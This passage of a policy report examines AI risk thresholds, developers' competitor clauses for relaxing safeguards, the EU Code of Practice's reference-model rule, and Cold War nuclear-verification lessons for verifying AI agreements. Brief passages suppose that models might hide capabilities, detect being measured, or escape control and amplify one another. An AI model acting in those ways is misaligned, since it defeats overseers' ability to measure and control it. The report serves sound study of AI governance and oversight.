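Over ten years at the same rate, the probability is about 63%. To keep the combined yearly probability at 1%, each developer's would have to stay below about 0.1%.

Developers' systems may share weaknesses, so the events may not be independent. In the extreme case, one flaw affects all ten developers at once. The yearly chance of any event falls back to 1%, but ten events happen together. The average is one event every ten years in both cases. A government that worries most about very large disasters might prefer independent failures, even though it would see severe events more often.

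Someone also has to decide how to divide the total risk allowed. US regulators once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, each at 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. A launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from blast. An AI regulator could likewise set one total for the industry and let developers trade shares of it, but it would have to decide what happens when a new developer enters the market.

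The unit of the limit matters too. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. If B's agents meet a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 runs, they could still fail 10 times in a million runs and 10,000 times in a billion. Customers who use the agents for a fixed amount of work may accept a limit per run, but a regulator concerned with total harm needs a limit per year.

No single developer can check the total number of failures, because each sees only its own. Developers could use multiparty computation to add up their figures without revealing them to each other, but somebody would still have to act if the total were too high.

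*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap within individual companies. Developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons separately, and often don't explain how to combine them. It is therefore unclear whether a model with several risks just below their limits is acceptable overall.

### What developers and the EU have adopted

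Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI developers state directly how much risk is too much by setting risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can also measure different dangers in the same units, which helps it see where extra safety work would prevent the most harm.

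Most developers use capability thresholds instead. These are abilities, such as giving useful help with making a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. Ziosi and colleagues compared five frameworks in 2025 and found that Meta's linked its thresholds to stopping development or withholding release, while Anthropic's matched each threshold with a set of safety and security standards. Anthropic had modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It was unclear whether the same level meant the same risk in different areas.

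*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many also avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider", even for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could manage risk better or worse in practice than its score suggests.

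*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it. "Severe harm" is probably too vague, but "at most one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs" could be specific enough.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets no numerical limit either. Developers that sign it must write their own criteria for accepting each risk. These criteria normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and may add estimates of risk.

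Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. They must allow a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, for later improvements in those abilities, and for safeguards that people bypass. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not proceed until they have reduced it, and they may have to withdraw a model already on sale. They send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

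In Europe the developer proposes the limit and the AI Office can examine the reasoning, whereas in US aviation the regulator sets the limit. The European approach uses what developers know about their own models, but two developers could choose very different limits for the same harm. Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2026 review that such inconsistency makes it hard for outsiders to understand the risks and developers' choices.

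### When nobody can estimate the probability

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with a limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per developer per year, a regulator relying on experience alone would need 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that it was being met. Koessler and colleagues accept that this difficulty is the main weakness of their proposal. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

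Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, separate experts might estimate the chances that attackers would come up with the idea, acquire the organism, grow it, prepare it as a weapon and release it. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance of the whole attack, but it also combines their errors. Suppose the result is 1 in 100,000 and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 (3^√5), so the true chance could be from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,500. That range includes the limit of 1 in 10,000. If all five experts erred in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243.

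Researchers are trying to base such estimates on more evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that starts with the risk without AI, divides an attack into steps, and uses test scores to estimate how much a model would help with each. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because attacks are common enough to provide a baseline, while loss of control over an AI system has no comparable history.

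Developers also have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk if a high one would block a release, and this much uncertainty would make that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use several outside assessors.

Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem. A tester can find out whether a model gives a beginner useful help with a dangerous task without knowing how many people would attempt it. If the model can't help, the developer can rule out that route to catastrophe. If it can, the developer must add safeguards before going further. The result is still uncertain because a model might hide its ability, but it is much easier to check than a probability of 1 in 10,000.

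However, somebody still has to decide how much capability is too much, and that decision depends on the same unknown probabilities. Suppose a government will accept at most one extra biological attack in 10,000 years, and its intelligence agencies believe that five groups attempt one each year. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 50,000. The developer would look for the test score at which its model gives that much help and use that score as its capability threshold. If the agencies later found that 50 groups were trying each year, the permitted help would fall to a tenth, even though the model hadn't changed. The developer wouldn't know to lower its threshold unless the government told it.

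Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. For now, risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them. They could carry more weight as they become more reliable.

Capability thresholds don't help A much with its original question. Any agent that can edit a customer's files can probably also delete them, so A needs to know how often it does. Those failures are common enough to count, so A can set a numerical limit for them and test B's agents against it. For catastrophes too rare to count, A would have to rely on capability tests and on B's safeguards.

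## When may a developer act on its judgement of a rival's model?

A has been judging B's agents to decide whether to use them. A developer may also judge a rival's model to decide how strictly to guard its own. Suppose A makes customers prove who they are before its model will answer advanced questions about viruses. B then releases a model that seems equally capable, but doesn't require this proof. Anyone A turns away can go to B, so A may wonder whether its check is still useful.

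A is asking about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. Here the baseline is a world that already contains B's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This baseline is unusual. An aviation company, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

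### What the developers' clauses allow

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, as revised in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that:

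- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this;
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. A less noticed passage covers ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions above don't apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

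The clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency and in consultation with governments, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. Under the May 2025 version, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

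In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company removed the sentence stating this condition in September 2025. It kept the option of adjusting its security levels, which protect a model's weights from theft, when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

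Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, if Meta's model and a rival's could both enable the scenario, both could fall below the threshold. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which it can do even if a rival's model would too. Meta still compares each new model with a group of similar ones, including other companies' models, partly to judge which safeguards apply.

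OpenAI plans to change its framework. In 2025 it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the framework would "evolve". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the competitor clause.

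OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since then. On 5 November it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two OpenAI posts describe its newer practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, mentions work on a framework for safety cases that would cover training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Both posts are about safeguards that OpenAI has added. OpenAI has promised to say so if it ever lowers any under the competitor clause.

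### The case for relaxing safeguards

A developer should relax its identity check because of a rival's model only if that model is at least as capable as its own in the dangerous area, the rival's safeguards are weaker, and lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

A's case is strongest if B has published its model's weights. Attackers can then download the model, train away its refusals and run it without monitoring, and B can never recall it. If A's model is no more capable than B's, A's check may stop hardly any attackers. It would still turn away some vaccine researchers and use money and staff that A could spend on a danger it can reduce. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave reasons of this kind. Anthropic expected to add little to the risk in such a case, and OpenAI pointed out that a rival's unguarded model would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

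There is also a commercial reason, though Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks states it. Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that keeps them when its rivals don't may fall behind. A could argue that falling behind matters for safety too, because customers who leave A for B will use the less protected model. But a reputation for safety can win customers and staff, and protect a company when something goes wrong.

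### Is the rival's model as capable?

If A overestimates B's model, it may relax its safeguards even though attackers could not have got the same help from B. A's ordinary caution makes this mistake more likely. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, reports that OpenAI has treated its own models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

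It is sensible for a developer to assume its own model has a dangerous capability if it can't rule that out, because the result is more protection. Applying the same rule to a rival's model would be reckless, because the less the developer knew about that model, the harder it would be to rule out a dangerous capability and the easier it would be to justify dropping its own check. OpenAI's competitor clause avoids this by requiring rigorous confirmation. Anthropic's clause of May 2025 also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

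Confirmation is hard to get even with full access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. An outsider has to rely on its own tests of the public product and on B's published scores, which B may have obtained by different methods or chosen to impress customers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked more advanced on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on the US government's, so a developer that relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks could have relaxed its safeguards too early.

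### Are the rival's safeguards weaker?

The dangerous mistake here is for A to underestimate B's safeguards. Suppose A sends 200 forbidden requests to B's service and the model answers 30 of them, or 15%, while A's own model answers 4, or 2%. B's safeguards look much weaker. But suppose B also reviews the accounts behind such requests and closes 90% of them before the user has learned enough to do harm, while A closes none. If each request stands for one attacker, 1.5% of attackers get through at B and 2% at A. A tested only the model's answers, so it missed the account reviews, which were B's most important safeguard.

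B may keep its account reviews secret so that attackers can't learn about them, which also hides them from A. Williams and colleagues add that companies can reach equivalent results by different methods, such as filtering training data or training a model to refuse, so B's safeguards aren't necessarily weaker because they differ from A's. They also find that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. A isn't a neutral judge either, and may overrate its own safeguards and underrate B's, especially when finding B's weaker would save it money.

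### How much risk would A add?

A second dangerous model might not add to the risk of misuse, since an attacker may need only one. Williams and colleagues consider the case where A lowers its safeguards to B's level and the two models are equally capable. The total risk of misuse then stays the same only if attackers know that B's model will help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

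Suppose 100 people a year look for help with an attack. Of these, 70 know that B's model would help, and 60 of the 70 can get it working. If A drops its check, the number who can get help rises from 60 to 100. If B's model has open weights, it is easier to study and its safeguards are easier to remove, which supports the first two premises. But an attacker needs suitable hardware and some skill to run it, so moving to it from a closed service can be harder than moving between two closed services.

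The condition about using both models together can fail even when their test scores are identical. Suppose an attack needs both planning and laboratory work. With B's model, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 20% chance of getting the laboratory work right. With A's model, the figures are reversed. If the steps are independent, either model alone gives the attacker a 10% chance of success. An attacker who uses B's model for planning and A's for the laboratory work has a 25% chance. If A relied on a benchmark that averaged the two skills, it would see equal scores and wrongly conclude that its model added no risk.

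The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice or encouraging a user's delusions, because the total harm depends on how many people use each model. Suppose A and B have 10 million users each, and A's model harms 10 users per million a year while B's harms 30. If A relaxes its safeguards and its rate rises to 20, the total number of users harmed rises from 400 to 500 a year, assuming nobody switches models.

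| | Harmed by A's model | Harmed by B's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| A relaxes them | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| A relaxes them and wins half of B's users | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| A relaxes them and wins all of B's users | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If nobody switches, the number of people harmed rises by a quarter, even though A's safeguards remain better than B's throughout, as OpenAI's clause would require. A could reply that it will attract customers from B's more dangerous product, but in this example it would have to attract all of them to bring the number of people harmed back to its original level.

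Each system also adds its own loss-of-control risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model could double the probability, and if several escaped, they might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour. A's model therefore adds to the risk even if B is reckless. It would add little only in an extreme case like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. If B's model were 90% likely to cause a global catastrophe by itself, a 1% risk from A's would raise the total by only 0.1 percentage points. But A would need very good evidence about B before acting on a figure like 90%.

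OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between these kinds of risk. It covers every category the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where a rival's dangerous model does little to reduce the danger that a developer's own model adds. The clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should rule out most such cases, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

Even if A adds almost nothing to the total, a court might still hold it responsible. Williams and colleagues compare this to a case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. The worker would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had not exposed him, yet some legal systems hold all five liable. A would be in a worse position than a company that never took precautions, because its original identity check shows that it knew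 about the danger.

### When several developers follow the same rule

A is unlikely to be the only developer watching B. Suppose five developers each assess B's safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it may relax its own. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Once that developer relaxes its safeguards, they may actually be weaker than everyone else's, which would give the other four a real reason to relax theirs, even though the first decision was a mistake.

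Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safety standards above its rival's limits how far standards can fall, because developers that all made this promise could not keep undercutting one another, though they could all still lower their standards to just above the weakest developer's.

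Standards can also slip gradually. If each of ten decisions raises the total risk by 3%, each developer could reasonably call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk by 34%. Developers could see the increase by measuring against a fixed baseline. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI measures how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Rivals' new models don't raise that baseline, as they would if it included the latest models.

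### The EU's rule on reference models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets a developer compare its model with another. If the developer has good reason to think its model is about as safe as one that is already acceptable, it can skip some tests and paperwork. That second model has to be safe, whereas OpenAI's clause lets a developer relax its own precautions because a rival's model is poorly protected.

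Appendix 2 sets three conditions for a safe reference model:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
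3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess that model fully itself, including its parameters (weights). A developer that downloads an open model therefore doesn't qualify for this presumption if the model's maker has kept other necessary information private.

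The developer must then show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. These benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous, so a higher score counts against the new model. Finally, the developer must not know of any difference between the models, in their safeguards or anything else, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. If the developer lacks information about the reference model or has imprecise measurements, it must add a sufficiently wide safety margin.

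The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. If the model qualifies, the developer need not bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk or give outsiders free access to study the model for it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still explain the comparison to the AI Office and conclude that the model's risks are acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

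The Code does make one exception based on what others have released, exempting a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as in A's best case, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. A's claim about capability is also easiest to check in this case, because anyone can test the open model. The exemption covers only protection against theft and unauthorised access. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a developer may reason the same way about other safeguards.

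### One case under both rules

Suppose developers A and B have models that both score 72% on a public set of 500 biology questions. B's model is closed, and B has published nothing about its safeguards. A wants to drop its identity check and avoid paying for an independent evaluation.

| | OpenAI's competitor clause | EU rule on reference models |
|---|---|---|
| What A could gain | Permission to drop the identity check | Permission to skip the independent evaluation |
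| What A must show about B's model | It has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | It is acceptably safe, and A has sufficient visibility into it |
| What the equal scores contribute | Some evidence of capability | Part of the comparison, if the benchmark is suitable |
| Effect of not knowing B's safeguards | A can't confirm that they are weaker, or that its own would stay stronger | A can't show sufficient visibility |
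| Result | A keeps the check | A commissions the evaluation, or uses another reference model |

Neither rule lets A drop the check, but OpenAI's leaves more to A's own judgement. Nobody outside the company has to agree that it has "rigorously confirmed" anything, and the clause doesn't define "comparable" or "meaningfully". A could treat its 200 forbidden requests as confirmation if it were determined to drop the check. It would have to announce the decision and share supporting information, so critics could object, though perhaps only after the check had been dropped.

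A could also avoid the clause by using the passage on baseline risk. A would then look for public evidence of B's safeguards and find none. The framework doesn't specify whether A should conclude that B has no safeguards or only that A doesn't know. If A assumed B had none, it could count B's model as part of a high baseline and decide that a weaker check was enough. Anthropic's May 2025 clause would still have required A to believe that B lacked equivalent safeguards, but it set no standard of proof.

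The EU rule also has vague terms. It presumes visibility in two situations but doesn't rule it out in others, so A might argue that it had learned enough from a long exchange of tests and documents with B. A would have to make that argument in its report to the AI Office, and the less B had shared, the wider A's safety margin would have to be.

A's easier option is to use its own previous model, since the Code presumes A has visibility into it. Suppose that model scored 70% on the same kind of test and the new one scores 72%. If A treats the scores as coming from two independent samples of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the true gain extends to about 7.6 points. To call the gain negligible, A would need a longer test or a convincing reason why a gain of 7.6 points would not matter.

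Even if A succeeded, it would be allowed only to do less testing. Dropping the identity check would be a difference in safeguards, and if the change could be expected to raise the risk materially, the new model would no longer qualify.

A might also try to justify dropping the check by writing criteria for acceptable risk that take B's model as the baseline. The Code leaves these criteria to developers and lets them study the capabilities of other models on the market as evidence. Williams and colleagues consider the EU's AI Act ambiguous on whether such a baseline is allowed.

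OpenAI already works under both sets of rules. In May 2026 it introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public account of how it follows the EU Code, and described its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the new framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. So even if a rival's release met every condition of the competitor clause, OpenAI would still have to show that the risk from its own model was acceptable with the weaker safeguards.

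## What can rival states verify about each other's systems?

A government can't subpoena a rival state or demand an audit as a condition of a contract with it. The United States was in this position during the Cold War, when it had to judge the size of Soviet nuclear tests from outside. For years it relied on a formula worked out largely from its own tests.

### Reading Soviet tests through American ground

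In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, so stations thousands of kilometres away could record Soviet tests. Analysts measured the size of the waves, corrected for distance and expressed the result as a magnitude, *m*. They then worked out the yield, *Y*, which is the energy of the explosion in kilotons, from a formula of this form:

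*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y* + bias correction

Analysts need explosions of known yield to find *a* and *b*. The United States had declassified enough of its own yields to establish the relationship accurately for its Nevada test site (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). Analysts also had yields for some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced only a few of its own.

Seismic signals from nuclear tests in Nevada turned out to be a poor guide to Soviet tests. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the fast compression waves that analysts mainly used. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that carries these waves well, so the same bomb gave a stronger signal there than in Nevada. Seismologists compared P waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, and put the difference at about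 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the true bias is 0.35 and *b* is 0.75, an analyst who makes no correction will overestimate the yield by a factor of:

10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation of about 290 kilotons. A bias of 0.3 would make the estimated yield 2.5 times the true yield, and a bias of 0.4 would make it 3.4 times.

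The US government applied a correction and raised it several times as evidence accumulated, but experts still disagreed about its size. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten could come out above the limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above it. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 come out at 140 to 161 kilotons and average 150.

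Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary around the true yield. The US government said its seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. About half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would therefore look like violations.

A state that cheated couldn't have made much use of this scatter. A 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of being estimated below 150 kilotons, but the chance of this happening five times in a row is only about 1 in 2,500. Bias, however, pushes every estimate the same way, so recording more Soviet tests would only have made the analysts surer of a wrong answer. Similarly, A can't learn how B's agents differ from A's by collecting more data on A's agents.

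### Measuring a bomb at the other side's site

To settle the size of the bias, seismologists needed a Soviet explosion whose yield they could measure another way. The two governments arranged this in 1988 through the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, starting at the deep end. Equipment at the surface tracks how quickly the undamaged length shrinks, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Larger explosions drive faster shock waves, so scientists who know the properties of the surrounding rock can calculate the yield. The US government claimed the method was accurate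 to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

The cable measurement doesn't depend on how waves travel long distances through the Earth, so its errors are independent of the seismic method's. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, and each side could compare the seismic readings with a yield it had measured itself. These comparisons confirmed the bias in the seismic method.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the treaty, which made such measurements routine. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the protocol let each side measure the explosion at the other's site or record it from seismic stations inside the other's territory. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, each side could send inspectors to examine the site. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. The US Senate had withheld approval partly because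 it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough.

The cable can measure only the explosions that the other side announces. A state could try to hide a smaller test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the seismic signal up to 70 times weaker. Experts thought nobody could do this secretly above 10 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, they had no convincing evidence that monitors could tell a muffled test from a small earthquake or a quarry blast. A limit of 150 kilotons was therefore much easier to verify than a complete ban would have been. Whether a few undetected small tests would matter was a political judgement, like A's choice of a tolerable error rate.

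### Sharing missile warnings

The United States and Russia later tried sharing data as it arrived. Officials feared that the date change on 1 January 2000 would confuse old computers, including those that warn of missile attacks, and that one side might react to an attack that wasn't happening. For a few weeks around the New Year, American and Russian officers watched launch data from American sensors together at a temporary centre in Colorado. If Russia's warning system had shown incoming missiles, the Russian officers there could have checked the warning against the American data and telephoned Moscow.

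In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent version of the temporary centre in Moscow, called the Joint Data Exchange Center, with both countries supplying data. It never opened, because the two governments argued over taxes and liability for accidents during the work, and then relations worsened. These obstacles had little to do with the technology, which the temporary centre had already shown could work.

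### What carries over to AI

States could calibrate their testing methods on each other's systems. A state that tests a rival's models with tools built for its own may misread the results, as the United States misread Soviet nuclear tests. Anthropic had a small version of this problem when its plain-text format, built for Claude, caused errors in OpenAI's models. A joint test on models from both countries, with both sides scoring every answer, could expose that kind of bias.

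Nuclear experts also suggested lowering the limit on tests in stages. The two sides would start at 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, and install a network designed to detect much smaller tests. They would lower the limit once they had learned how well the network worked. States could similarly start with rules for the largest AI data centres and then extend them to smaller ones.

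The yield of an underground nuclear test is a single physical quantity. A cable and a seismometer both measure it, so states can check one reading against the other. No single number measures an AI system's safety. The same model can protect customers' files and still help someone make a biological weapon, and its behaviour can change with the language of the request and the tools or permissions it is given. The two states would have to agree on a long list of harms and situations before they could compare their systems.

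Calibration also lasts much longer for a test site than for a model, because the rock under Kazakhstan will be the same next year, while a developer can replace a model in an afternoon. Unlike a bomb, a model may also be able to detect that it is being measured.

The closest equivalent to nuclear yield in AI is the amount of computing used to train a model. This is a physical quantity, roughly the number of chips multiplied by how fast and how long they run. The chips sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore begin with chips.

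### Checking how a rival uses its chips

If the United States and China made an agreement on AI, each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with checking where the chips are. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but each government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

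Alternatively, chips could prove roughly where they are by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back after *t* seconds:

distance from the server ≤ 300,000 km per second × *t*/2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If a state extracted the key, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place.

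The next step is to find out how the chips are used. Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 5 million chip-hours to train a model without telling the other. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can match 20.5 million of them to permitted work, 1.1 million remain, which is too few for a training run that would break the agreement.

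Inspectors could check the data centre's records by rerunning parts of a sample of the recorded jobs and comparing the results. They would have to do this on computers that both states trust, because a job's code and data may be secret. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult, and that measurements such as power use would probably not be enough to identify the work if a state were trying to disguise it.

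The larger difficulty is that developers can spread training across many sites. If five data centres each have 1.1 million unexplained chip-hours, the total of 5.5 million is enough for one banned run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

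Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. A group that runs a model for customers and writes 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. If the group were training a model with 400 billion parameters jointly with other groups, it would have to share its updates to those parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, one full set of updates is 800 gigabytes, which would take about 23 days to send at that rate. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit might only slow training down. But inspectors could enforce it without reading any of the rival's code.

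### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. The inspecting state has to confirm that:

- the other state has described its declared computing work accurately;
- the models, data and code in that work have the properties the agreement requires;
- its known data centres aren't doing any undeclared work;
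- it has no secret data centres.

They propose six layers of verification and argue that each, once fully developed, could cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
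| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Has unsolved technical problems, and probably needs separate trusted computers |
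| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | May not need the rival's cooperation | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

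Several imperfect layers can together provide strong evidence if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. For now, states could use little more than the last three, which at the same rate would miss one violation in eight. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until researchers have made substantial progress.

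Those three layers may also fail together. A government that can frighten employees out of reporting a violation can probably coach them for interviews too. Butler and Finelli's warning against assuming that failures in flight software are independent applies here.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection, but it leaves out any dangerous system that someone can build or run with less. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and many of the devices it describes don't exist yet.

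Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computing | No | Maybe |
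| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

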